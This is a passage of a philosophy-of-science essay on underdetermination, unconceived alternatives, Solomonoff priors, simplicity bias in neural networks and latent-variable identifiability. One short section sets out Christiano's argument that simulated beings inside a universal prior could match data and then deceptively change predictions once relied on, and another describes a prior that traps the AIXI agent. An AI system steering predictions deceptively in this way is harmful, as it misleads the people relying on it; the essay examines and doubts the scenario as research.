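| C, none of the above | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.51, so T's posterior is 0.40/0.51, or about 0.78. Someone who left out the catch-all would divide by 0.43 and get 0.93.

The trouble is that nobody knows C's likelihood. The catch-all covers many theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable each one is if C is true:

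P(E | C) = Σₖ P(E | Tₖ) × P(Tₖ | C).

We would need a list of the theories to calculate this average, but nobody has thought of them. T's posterior would be 0.93 if C's likelihood were 0 and 0.63 if it were 1. C's prior is also a guess. If we raise it to 0.6 and divide the remaining 0.4 between T and R in the same proportion as before, T's posterior drops to 0.44 even with the original likelihoods. Only the comparison between the known theories doesn't depend on what we assume about C, and T ends up about 13 times as probable as R.

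Stanford's history is evidence about these unknown numbers. If the catch-all has regularly contained theories that fitted the evidence as well as the accepted one, we should perhaps give it a likelihood close to T's. But that is not enough to reach his conclusion. If both have a likelihood of 0.8, the result favors neither over the other, so the odds stay at 5 to 2 in favor of T, and T's posterior is still 0.68. To make T improbable, we would also need historical evidence that the unknown theories deserve a large share of the prior.

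### Whether the past is a fair sample

In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) doubts that history shows this. He grants for the sake of argument that individual scientists are bad at thinking of alternatives, but denies that science as a whole must be. Following the philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, he notes that Stanford's three theorists worked within about 25 years of one another, in a much smaller scientific community than today's, and that other biologists soon thought of what they had missed.

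Stanford means his argument to cover communities as well as individual scientists. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006) describes the repeated failures of both to think of alternatives. A community can also overlook an idea that is already in print. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed them until 1900.

Stanford's main reply is that more people and time will not be enough if the supply of serious alternatives is unlimited, as he suspects. Ruhmkorff answers that Stanford has given no evidence of this, and that even if people are bad at thinking of serious alternatives, it doesn't follow that there usually are any.

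Ruhmkorff also thinks that Stanford's sample is biased, because it consists of theories that scientists later replaced. Scientists seldom return to a theory they have rejected, so a replacement will nearly always be something new. If we look only at replaced theories, we are therefore almost certain to find that each had an unconceived alternative. The three theories of heredity were also successive attempts to explain the same thing, so most of them were bound to be wrong.

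Suppose that biologists have refuted four theories of heredity and accept a fifth. If these five are the only serious possibilities and one of them is true, refuting the other four proves the fifth. But the four refutations are only weak evidence for the fifth if there are a thousand serious possibilities. The historical record is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how many possibilities there are.

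This seems to me the most damaging objection to the new induction, but it doesn't restore confidence in elimination.

Ruhmkorff acknowledges that anyone who believes a theory because its rivals have failed needs a reason to think there are no other rivals, and that realists have not yet given one.

Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that most of the relevant history is recent. The number of scientific publications has doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years. If it doubles every 20 years, the share of all scientific work done in the last *n* years is 1 − 2^(−*n*/20), which is seven eighths for the last 60 years. Fahrbach claims that scientists have kept practically all of their most successful theories in this period. K. Brad Wray replied that earlier generations could have said the same. At that rate of growth, seven eighths of all the science done by 1900 dated from after 1840, and Newton's mechanics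 had survived that whole period, but Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Fahrbach can answer that today's best theories have passed many more tests, but most scientists who rely on a theory are not looking for an alternative to it.

Michael Devitt objected, also in 2011, that scientists have become steadily better at learning about unobservable things, largely because of new instruments and methods, so past failures are a poor guide. A defender of Stanford can reply that a better microscope helps biologists test ideas, not think of them. The history of heredity suggests that microscopes help with both. Early in the twentieth century, watching chromosomes pair up and separate under the microscope led Walter Sutton to propose that they carry Mendel's hereditary factors.

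Stanford has since argued that modern science may be worse at finding radical alternatives. Darwin lived on his own money and needed nobody's permission to work on pangenesis. Most scientists today depend on grants, and the experts who review proposals tend to prefer projects likely to succeed by existing standards. Expensive experiments with large teams also make it harder to pursue an unlikely idea. But there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's time, which may offset these pressures. It is hard to say which matters more, because nobody can count the theories that people would have proposed under a different system.

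### What biologists accepted

Novick and Scholl raise a different objection, that most biologists never believed pangenesis. Darwin was privately confident of it, although he called it "provisional" in print. The critic George Henry Lewes praised it in 1868 for bringing so many facts together, but complained that nobody had shown gemmules exist or can do what Darwin needed. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino made the same complaint a year later.

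According to Novick and Scholl, both critics were applying an old standard, the *vera causa* or "true cause" ideal. Biologists who follow it want evidence that a cause exists and that it can produce the effect, beyond its ability to explain the facts. Stanford's argument is about theories that scientists accept because they explain things better than any known rival, so it would not apply to theories that meet this standard.

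Calvin Bridges came close to meeting it in 1916 with an experiment on fruit flies. The gene for white eyes is on the X chromosome. Females normally have two X chromosomes and males have one. When a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white, but a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons have red. Bridges suggested that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so that an egg gets both or neither. An egg with both can produce a white-eyed daughter, and an egg with neither can produce a red-eyed son, whose only X comes from his father. Under the microscope, Bridges found the extra chromosome in the white-eyed daughters. They had the same parents as the ordinary flies and differed only in where their X chromosomes came from, so these chromosomes had to carry the gene.

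Biologists used similar reasoning to identify the chemical that genes are made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that DNA from a dangerous strain of bacteria could permanently turn a harmless strain into the dangerous kind. Skeptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. Avery's group showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein stopped the effect, and later work reduced the protein to at most 0.02% of the extract. One skeptic then suggested that the DNA might be protecting a tiny amount of active protein.

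Alternatives therefore remained, as Novick and Scholl admit, but they were much narrower than before. Each proposed a contaminant or intermediate step that biologists could look for. The finding that these extracts transform bacteria would stand even if the correct explanation were one nobody had imagined.

This limits Stanford's argument without refuting it. Biologists can isolate DNA, add it and take it away, but cosmologists can't manipulate the early universe. The new induction is therefore most worrying in fields where scientists must rely on explanation alone.

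### The parts of a theory that survive

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, grants that unconceived alternatives are a normal part of science but thinks that realists can accept this and remain realists, as long as they can say which parts of today's theories will survive when better ones replace them.

Stanford objects that this achieves little unless realists can identify those parts in advance, because it is easy to look back at a discarded theory and call whatever survived the essential part. Chakravartty answers that realists should trust claims about properties that scientists can manipulate in detail. J. J. Thomson and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but both believed that it has negative charge, and experimenters could use that charge to move electrons in predictable ways. Similarly, Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface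 reflects survived in Maxwell's theory, even though physicists later gave up the ether Fresnel believed in.

By this test, a realist in 1870 would have had little confidence in gemmules, because nobody could do anything with them. Chakravartty therefore thinks the theories of heredity are weak evidence against realism.

The test lets realists say something in advance, but it also reduces what they claim. A physicist could know a lot about the electron's charge and still be badly wrong about what an electron is. Stanford wanted to cast doubt on the fuller account of what such things are, and Chakravartty doesn't try to defend all of it.

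### What an unsuccessful search is worth

If scientists have looked hard for alternatives to a theory and found none, that may be evidence for the theory. In 2015, Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger worked out the conditions under which this *no-alternatives argument* holds. Dawid became interested in it because supporters of string theory, which has little direct experimental evidence, often say there is no other way to unify physics.

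The argument works through the number of alternatives. Suppose we think it equally likely that a theory has few serious rivals or many. If it has few, the chance that it is right is 0.8, and if it has many, 0.2, so its probability is 0.5. Scientists then search for rivals and find none. If the chance of such a failure is 0.9 when there are few rivals and 0.3 when there are many, the probability that there are few rises to

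0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

The theory's own probability rises to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, even though nobody has made a new observation.

But if scientists are as bad at finding alternatives as Stanford believes, so that they would fail 80% of the time even when there were many, the same calculation gives only 0.52. Failing to find an alternative is good evidence that none exists only if we would probably have found one if it did exist. Dawid and colleagues recognize that a search can also fail because the problem is hard. Their argument is valid, but how much it supports a particular theory depends on how good scientists are at finding alternatives, which is the question Stanford raised.

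### Searching by machine

A search that finds no alternatives is more informative when the searcher is better. Spelda and Stritecky propose using machine learning to look for possibilities that people miss because of the way human minds work. Their method uses two neural networks. The *generator* turns random numbers into artificial data, such as a map of matter in the universe. The *discriminator* learns to tell real examples from artificial ones, while the generator learns to make examples that the discriminator misclassifies as real. If training goes well, the generator produces new examples that look as though they came from the same source as the real ones.

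Cosmologists already use such networks because they are fast. One network can produce maps of cosmic hydrogen about 100,000 times faster than a conventional simulation. Spelda and Stritecky hope that unfamiliar examples will show scientists what else is possible given their evidence, so that fewer alternatives surprise them later. They accept that generators often keep producing the same few kinds of example, and that there is no general guarantee that an odd one reflects a real possibility rather than an error, so people still have to check.

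A more basic problem is that the method generates new data rather than new theories. The cosmological networks were trained on simulations that assumed standard physics. If the training worked perfectly, their maps would have the same statistical distribution as the simulated ones and would fit standard physics equally well. The method could reveal surprising consequences of a theory, but it would not produce a rival to it. Spelda and Stritecky also mention a network that generates new versions of supersymmetry, a proposed extension of particle physics. That is closer to searching for theories, though physicists had already defined the family to search.

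Recent AI discoveries are stronger evidence that machines can find what people have overlooked. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs that design physics experiments. One found a new way to entangle photons, and physicists learned from it. Another produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than the ones hundreds of researchers had developed over decades. After six months of study, Krenn and his colleagues still did not understand why these designs work. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, sometimes with constructions that specialists had missed.

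These successes support Stanford's view of human theorists, since they show that long human effort can leave good ideas undiscovered, but they don't show that machines can find rivals to our best scientific theories. Software can calculate a detector's sensitivity from accepted physics, and a proof checker can confirm a mathematical construction, so it is clear whether the machine has succeeded. But a new theory of gravity or heredity might fit every known fact and still be false, and only further observation could show whether it was better than the old one.

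Krenn and Champion warn that hidden biases in an artificial scientist's design could also leave whole regions unexplored. If several systems share the same biases, their failure to find an alternative is little stronger evidence that none exists than one system's failure would be.

Researchers could use the history of heredity to test directly whether an AI system would think of alternatives that past scientists missed. They could give the system only the evidence that biologists had in 1868 and see whether it proposed that parents and children develop from the same hereditary material. The system would have to know nothing of later biology, which would be hard to guarantee for a model trained on modern text.

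## The mathematics of simplicity: when a preference for short theories settles the choice

Scientists usually choose between theories even when no evidence can decide between them. For example, someone could replace "force" throughout Newton's mechanics with "force 1 plus force 2", where the two can't be measured separately. The new theory would make the same predictions as Newton's, but no physicist would adopt it. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, thinks that such choices reveal what scientists value, and that here they value economy. But valuing economy does not by itself give them a reason to think the more economical theory is true. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and philosophers have tried to measure simplicity exactly and to prove what a preference for it achieves.

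### Description length and the Solomonoff prior

One way to measure the simplicity of a hypothesis is to write it as a computer program that outputs the data and count the program's length in bits (zeros and ones). The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A million zeros have low complexity because a two-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in 500 strings of bits of any given length can be shortened by ten bits or more.

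In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a prior. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance that *K* tosses spell out a particular program of *K* bits is 2^(−*K*), and this is the program's weight. The prior probability of the data *x* is then

P(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*),

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, leaving out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. A hypothesis whose shortest program has *K* bits gets a weight of about 2^(−*K*). Every pattern that a computer could produce therefore has some probability.

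Solomonoff later proved that a learner with this prior predicts well in the long run. If the process that generates the data has a weight of 2^(−*K*), the learner's expected total loss from not knowing that process is at most *K* bits, however long the data continue. Giving an event that occurs half its true probability adds one bit to this loss. For a law of 100 bits, the expected total loss is therefore equivalent to at most 100 such mistakes.

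Now suppose that a theory T has *K* bits, and that a parasitic rival copies T and adds an exception that takes 20 bits to describe. The prior odds in favor of T are

2^(−*K*) / 2^(−(*K* + 20)) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 to 1.

The likelihood ratio is 1 on data where the two theories agree, so the odds stay at about a million to one even after a trillion observations, and the prior alone settles the choice.

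This is decisive against any one rival, but much less so against all of them together. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one day in the next 2,870 years, so there are about a million theories of the form "T is true except on day *d*". If each takes 20 more bits to state than T, their combined weight is 2²⁰ × 2^(−(*K* + 20)) = 2^(−*K*), the same as T's. If T is true, each passing day will refute one of these rivals, but observation can't rule out any of van Fraassen's Newtonian universes. If it takes 20 bits to specify a nonzero velocity for the universe, a universe at rest is a million times as probable as any one of a million moving universes, but no more probable than all of them together. A learner with this prior could be confident of Newton's laws, which all these theories share, but not that the universe is at rest.

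### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Let *K*_A(*x*) and *K*_B(*x*) be the lengths of the shortest programs for *x* in two languages A and B, each able to express any computation. According to the *invariance theorem*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

|*K*_A(*x*) − *K*_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter, written in language A, that runs programs written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in B makes a program in A, so the shortest program in A is longer than the shortest program in B by at most the length of the interpreter. The same is true in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

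The constant does not depend on *x*, but it can easily be large enough to reverse the ranking of two theories whose lengths are close. Suppose *c* is 25 and language B has the rival's exception as a basic command, so switching the exception off takes extra bits.

| Language | Length of T | Length of the rival | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 bits | 120 bits | A million to one for T |
| B | 115 bits | 95 bits | A million to one for the rival |

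Neither length has changed by more than 25 bits, but the theory that was favored by a million to one is now disfavored by the same odds. Since the two lengths can move in opposite directions, a theory's advantage is certain to survive a change of language only if it exceeds 2*c*. If each interpreter takes up a thousand bytes (8,000 bits), an advantage of less than 16,000 bits could disappear.

In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify a natural choice of language by ranking languages according to how easily others can imitate them, but he found that no stable ranking exists. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that the choice matters only when there are few data, because the predictions become independent of the language as the data grow. They add that we can start with a great deal of data by including all existing scientific knowledge.

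This is a good answer when the evidence can distinguish the theories. In the example, 20 observations that are each twice as probable under T would bring a user of language B from a million to one against T to even odds, and 20 more would make it a million to one in favor. But if T and the rival always make the same predictions, users of A and B will come to agree about every future observation and still disagree about which theory is true, at a million to one each way.

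### Three criticisms of universal priors

A bad language does more harm to a learner that also has to act. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealized agent that predicts with a universal prior and takes whichever action it expects to earn the most reward. They constructed a language in which a very short program describes a world that behaves like an ordinary one as long as the agent sticks to a certain routine. If the agent ever departs from the routine, it never gets any reward again.

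An agent that follows the routine sees the same things in both worlds, so its observations never lower the probability it assigns to the punishing one. In one version, that probability stays at about 99% forever, and the agent sticks to the routine as long as it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. A single experiment would show which world it is in, but the agent always expects to lose too much reward by trying it. The language need not look very strange, since any ordinary program is only seven bits longer in it. Leike and Hutter note that pure prediction is safer, because changing the language then adds only a limited number of errors.

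Solomonoff's theorem shows that a learner who uses his prior, which favors short programs, predicts well in any computable world. Some writers have inferred that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, and so see the theorem as a proof of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, explains why this argument fails. A Bayesian who weights the computable hypotheses differently has the same guarantee, as long as each gets some weight. The total loss is at most −log₂ of the true hypothesis's weight, whatever the reason for that weight, so someone who preferred the longer of two theories would also predict well in the end. In fact, every computable way of assigning the weights corresponds to Solomonoff's prior in some language.

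The learner succeeds because we assumed that the world is computable, which put the true hypothesis on the list. Sterkenburg concludes, it seems rightly, that the argument only restates this assumption. The guarantee also covers only predictions, so it would not help with permanent ties.

The third criticism starts from the fact that nobody can calculate the prior. There is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right output, so one can't always find the shortest program. Solomonoff answered that the prior could be a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate, for instance by stopping the search after a fixed time. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that this answer conflicts with the claim that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run.

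His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can form a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor will never learn the sequence, although a computer can generate it and another predictor may learn it easily. If the predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, for example, the sequence could be all zeros. After a billion zeros, the predictor still gives the next zero a probability of one half, while a second predictor may be almost certain of it. Two approximations to the prior can therefore disagree forever, even about what will happen next. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that every computable method approximates the ideal in some language, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method.

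Neth proves that agreement is not guaranteed in general, but particular systems may still agree. To find out whether they will, we have to look at their actual biases.

### Simulated agents that steer the predictions

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may also be open to manipulation. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings. Such a program must also specify where in the simulated universe to read off its output. Beings who realized this could make the output match our data so far, then change it when somebody was relying on the prediction. Until then, their hypothesis would predict as well as the true one, so our data would not count against it. The first false prediction would expose them, but it might be enough to do harm.

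Which hypothesis starts out more probable depends on which has the shorter program. The program for the true hypothesis has to describe the laws of our universe and then pick out our data. Christiano suggested that the other program might be shorter, because the beings could work out which data were worth imitating. If this saved 20 bits, the false hypothesis would start out about a million times as probable as the true one.

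Nobody has calculated these lengths, and they depend on the language. The beings would also have to predict our data accurately from inside another universe. If they divided their output among a million targets, each target would get a millionth of the weight, which would cancel the advantage of a program 20 bits shorter. No real computer could simulate a universe to make a prediction, so it is doubtful that anything like this could happen inside a trained network. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to equate short hypotheses with true ones than as a forecast about real systems.

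### Why simpler curves often predict better

There are better defenses of simplicity than the one that Sterkenburg criticizes. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that simpler curves often make better predictions from noisy data. They relied on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate how well a fitted curve will predict new measurements. If the errors of measurement have a variance of 1, the score is

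−(total squared misfit)/2 − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable numbers in the curve's equation. Suppose we fit four kinds of curve to the same ten measurements.

| Curve | *k* | Squared misfit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line | 1 | 40 | −21 |
| Straight line | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Parabola | 3 | 7 | −6.5 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The polynomial passes through every point, but the straight line gets the best score. Each adjustable number lets a curve follow the errors in the data as well as the real trend. On average, each one lowers the squared misfit on the old data by 1 and raises it by 1 on new measurements at the same points. If the truth is a straight line, the total squared misfit on ten new measurements will average 12 for the fitted line and 20 for the polynomial.

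This reasoning doesn't assume that the world is simple. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn 2026) explains a similar result in machine learning theory in terms of the flexibility of a whole family of curves. If a family can fit only a few of the patterns that might turn up, a curve from it that fits the data well will probably also fit new data from the same source, whether or not the individual curves look simple. Counting a family's adjustable numbers can also mislead us about its flexibility. The family *y* = sin(*αx*) has only one, but by choosing *α* we can make the curve positive or negative at arbitrarily many suitably placed points, in any pattern we like.

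Forster and Sober's argument can't help us choose between theories that make the same predictions. The velocity of Newton's universe is an adjustable number, but it makes no difference to any prediction, so adjusting it can't fit the theory to errors in the data. Leaving it out makes the theory simpler but doesn't improve its predictions.

### Reaching the truth with the fewest changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly gave a different defense in the 2000s. Suppose a sealed machine releases marbles at unpredictable times until it stops for good, and we want to know the total. The simplest answer is always the number released so far. Say two have come out and somebody answers "three". If no more ever come, they must go back to "two" at some point or be wrong forever. But the machine may then release a third marble, which forces them to return to "three". Someone who always gave the number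 released so far would have changed their answer once instead of twice.

Kelly proved general versions of this result. Among the methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually, those that follow Occam's razor need the fewest changes of mind in the worst case. In science, the marbles stand for new effects that experiments might reveal, such as another particle or another bend in a curve.

The result doesn't make "two" more probable than "three", and we can't use it to work out when the machine has stopped. It also doesn't settle permanent ties, because Kelly compares methods that are sure to reach the truth, and no method is sure to do so when two theories share all their observational consequences. A physicist who chose Lorentz's ether theory in 1905 and never wavered would have changed their mind zero times, the same number as one who chose Einstein's theory and kept to it.

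### No free lunch

A learning machine faces contrastive underdetermination whenever it goes beyond its examples. Suppose it must learn a rule that gives "yes" or "no" for each combination of three switches. There are eight combinations, and the machine has seen the answers for six. The two missing answers can be filled in four ways. If we count all four equally, any guess gets one of the two answers right on average, whatever method produced it. In 1996 David Wolpert proved general results of this kind, known as *no-free-lunch theorems*. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

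Learners do better than this in practice because real problems are not a random sample of all possible rules. A learner succeeds if its inductive bias suits the problems it is given. Nobody designed most of the inductive bias of neural networks, so researchers have had to discover it by experiment.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard collection of pictures with random ones. Ordinary neural networks still learned the labels almost perfectly, which they could do only by memorizing them. Networks trained on the correct labels could therefore have memorized those too and learned nothing useful about new pictures, yet they classify new pictures well. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, something in the design or training must select a good function from the many that fit the examples perfectly.

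### The evidence that networks prefer simple functions

Chris Mingard and colleagues looked for this bias in 2025 by setting an untrained network's weights at random and recording which function it computed. The functions turned a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so if all were equally likely, a very simple one would almost never turn up. But simple functions turned up far more often than complicated ones. Sterkenburg reports that a function's probability roughly followed 2^(−*K*), where *K* is an estimate of its complexity from a standard file-compression method.

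Training adds its own bias towards some of the models that fit the data. Suppose a model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and has seen one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and the correct output 5. Many pairs of weights fit, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The usual training method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, every step changes them in the ratio 1 to 2, so they end at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), keeping a network's weights as small as possible already amounts to a very strong preference for functions with short programs.

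The evidence for some preference of this kind is good, but Sterkenburg and colleagues warn that calling it Occam's razor does not explain why networks succeed. The classical theorems connect good predictions with the inflexibility of a *family* of functions, but this preference is for simple *individual* functions, for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem. The preference helps only if the right answers tend to be simple in the network's sense. That might be true because the world has simple patterns or because people collect and organize data in ways that make patterns easy to find, or it might be true only in certain fields.

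### Whether different networks share one notion of simplicity

The small model above also shows how much simplicity depends on the way people encode the data. If someone records the second input in units a tenth of the size, it becomes 20 instead of 2. The same training then produces a model in which that input accounts for nearly all of the output. Each model has the smallest weights that fit the example perfectly for its units, but for a new case with inputs 1 and 0, the original predicts 1 and the new one predicts about 0.01.

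A network's preference for simple functions also depends on its design. Mingard and colleagues found that this preference weakened, and predictions got worse, when their networks combined a different *activation function* (the rule each unit uses to turn its input into an output) with large random weights. Damien Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that the preference comes from ReLU, a very common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They found ReLU networks close to ideal for classifying pictures but not for learning from tables of numbers.

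In 2023 Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Both tended to learn functions whose output seldom changes when one input changes, transformers more strongly. When the true rule depended on only a few of the inputs and some of the training labels were wrong, the transformers still learned the rule almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did badly on new cases.

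Common designs therefore seem to share a bias toward simple functions without ranking functions in the same order. When one pattern that fits the data is much simpler than another, they will probably favor the same one, as languages A and B would if one theory were shorter by more than 2*c*. When the difference is smaller, they may not. A function that is simple for a network may also be complicated for a physicist, so a network could predict planetary orbits accurately without using anything like Newton's law.

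## Theorems on whether learners with equal predictions share hidden variables

Two learners with different inductive biases may still end up making the same predictions. Whether they must then also agree about what lies behind their observations depends on conditions that mathematicians can state fairly exactly.

Suppose Alice explains some observations *x* with a latent variable *A*, and Bob explains the same observations with a latent variable *B*. They predict alike if, for every possible *x*,

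Σ P(*x* | *a*) P(*a*) = Σ P(*x* | *b*) P(*b*),

where each sum covers all the values of the latent variable. We can translate Alice's variable into Bob's terms if it is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of *B* could work out the value of *A*. The equation doesn't guarantee this, because very different terms can add up to the same total.

### Merging of opinions

A coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time. Alice is 90% sure it is fair and Bob is 90% sure it isn't, so she puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.53 and he puts it at 0.77. After they see 16 heads in 20 tosses, her forecast rises to 0.75 and his to 0.80.

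David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that forecasts converge like this under very general conditions. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the theorem, it requires that Bob give a positive probability to every event to which Alice does. Alice can then be certain that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero as the data accumulate. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) interprets this as a result about what Alice believes will happen. The theorem does not guarantee convergence if something happens that she had ruled out.

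Blackwell and Dubins's condition is stronger than it looks. Suppose Alice is certain that a coin is fair, while Bob spreads his probability evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1. If the coin is fair, his forecast for the next toss will approach hers. But she is certain that the share of heads will settle at exactly one half, while he gives that a probability of zero because it is one point among infinitely many, and no finite number of tosses will raise it. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that full merging is essentially impossible without the condition.

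Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees agreement only about future observations. It can't settle a dispute about the velocity of Newton's universe, because both sides make the same predictions from the start.

### Rotating the latent variables

A standard example shows how latent variables can differ while all predictions agree. Take a collection of pictures, each of a single gray disc. Alice's model has two latent variables, the disc's size *z*₁ and its brightness *z*₂, both measured from the average. She treats them as independent, with the standard bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The probability density of a pair is then

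(1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2),

which depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. Rotating the axes therefore doesn't change the distribution. Bob's axes are at 45 degrees to Alice's:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

His variables are also independent standard Gaussians. His *decoder*, the part of the model that turns latent variables into pictures, undoes the rotation and then works exactly as Alice's does. Both models therefore give every picture the same probability.

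| Disc | Alice's variables | Bob's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Large and bright | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Large and dark | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Small and bright | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) |

We can translate Alice's pair of variables into Bob's pair, but neither of Bob's variables is size or brightness. Any other angle would have worked equally well. The possible angles give a continuous range of concepts, the kind that would refute Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, as in his example of a gear's speed and temperature.

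Locatello and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond Gaussians. They studied "disentangled" representations, which keep the independent factors behind the data separate. If the factors are uniform, for instance, we can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate, and convert back. A disc at the 90th percentile for both size and brightness ends up at about the 96th percentile on one new variable and the 50th on the other. The new variables are still independent and uniform, but each depends on both old ones. According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the result covers any independent factors that have a probability density, even if the decoder adds random noise.

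*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that a representation that separates the factors in one of these models must mix those in the other. Both models produce the same data, so no one could tell which factors were real, even from infinitely many pictures. Locatello and colleagues leave open that a learner could separate the real factors in practice, because real data may have structure that suits the learner's inductive bias. Researchers then have to say what the bias is and why it suits the data.

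### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Restricting the decoder can exclude the rotated model. In 1994 Pierre Comon showed that if the observations are sums of independent latent variables in fixed proportions, and at most one variable is Gaussian, then the data determine the variables up to their order and scale. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and at its right-hand tip the vertical coordinate can only be zero, whereas elsewhere it can vary. The rotated coordinates therefore aren't independent, so a learner that requires independent variables has to reject them.

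Data from several sources can help even when the decoder is complicated. Suppose a second batch of disc pictures comes from a factory where size varies more, with a variance of 4 instead of 1, while brightness varies as before. The covariance of Bob's variables, which is zero when they are independent, is half the difference between the two variances:

(4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

So Bob's variables, unlike Alice's, are no longer independent. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that hidden concepts can be identified without assumptions about the form of the model if there is enough diversity between classes of data. Less diversity is often still enough to identify some of the concepts.

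Researchers can also recover the latent variables and the causal relations between them, under fairly weak assumptions, if they can intervene on every latent variable. *From causal to concept-based representation learning* (2024) objects that this requires at least as many interventions as latent variables, and that a complete description of natural images might involve far too many variables to intervene on each one.

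All these theorems prove uniqueness among models that meet some requirement, such as independent factors. Bob can keep his rotated variables if he accepts that they are correlated in the second factory. His predictions will be as good as Alice's, so no picture will be evidence against his model. The theorems show what follows from preferring independent causes, but that preference needs a separate justification.

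### Language models with equal predictions

Language models predict the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and their final step has a simple form. The network turns the text *x* into a list of *M* numbers, **f**(*x*), and has another list, **g**(*y*), for each possible next word *y*. The probability of *y* is

P(*y* | *x*) = exp(**f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*)) / Σ exp(**f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*′)),

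where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, and the sum covers all possible next words *y*′. The sum cancels when we compare *y* with a fixed word *y*₀:

log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*y*₀ | *x*) = **f**(*x*)·(**g**(*y*) − **g**(*y*₀)).

Now suppose a second model, with lists **f**′ and **g**′ of the same length, always gives the same probabilities. The left side is then the same for both models. Taking *M* different words *y* gives *M* equations, which we can write as *L***f**(*x*) = *L*′**f**′(*x*), where the rows of the matrices *L* and *L*′ are the differences between word lists. If the words are varied enough for *L* to have an inverse,

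**f**(*x*) = *L*⁻¹*L*′**f**′(*x*).

A single linear map therefore turns one model's representations of every text into the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues build on earlier proofs of this result in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), and point out that language models easily meet the condition on words. GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 possible next words, many times the count of numbers in each of its representations.

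This is a strong result, and it applies to a form of prediction that real systems use. If one model encodes whether a noun is plural along some direction, the other also encodes it along some direction. But the map between their representations may rotate and stretch them, so individual numbers needn't match, as with Alice's and Bob's discs. The result also covers only the last list of numbers before the prediction, which the two networks may compute in quite different ways.

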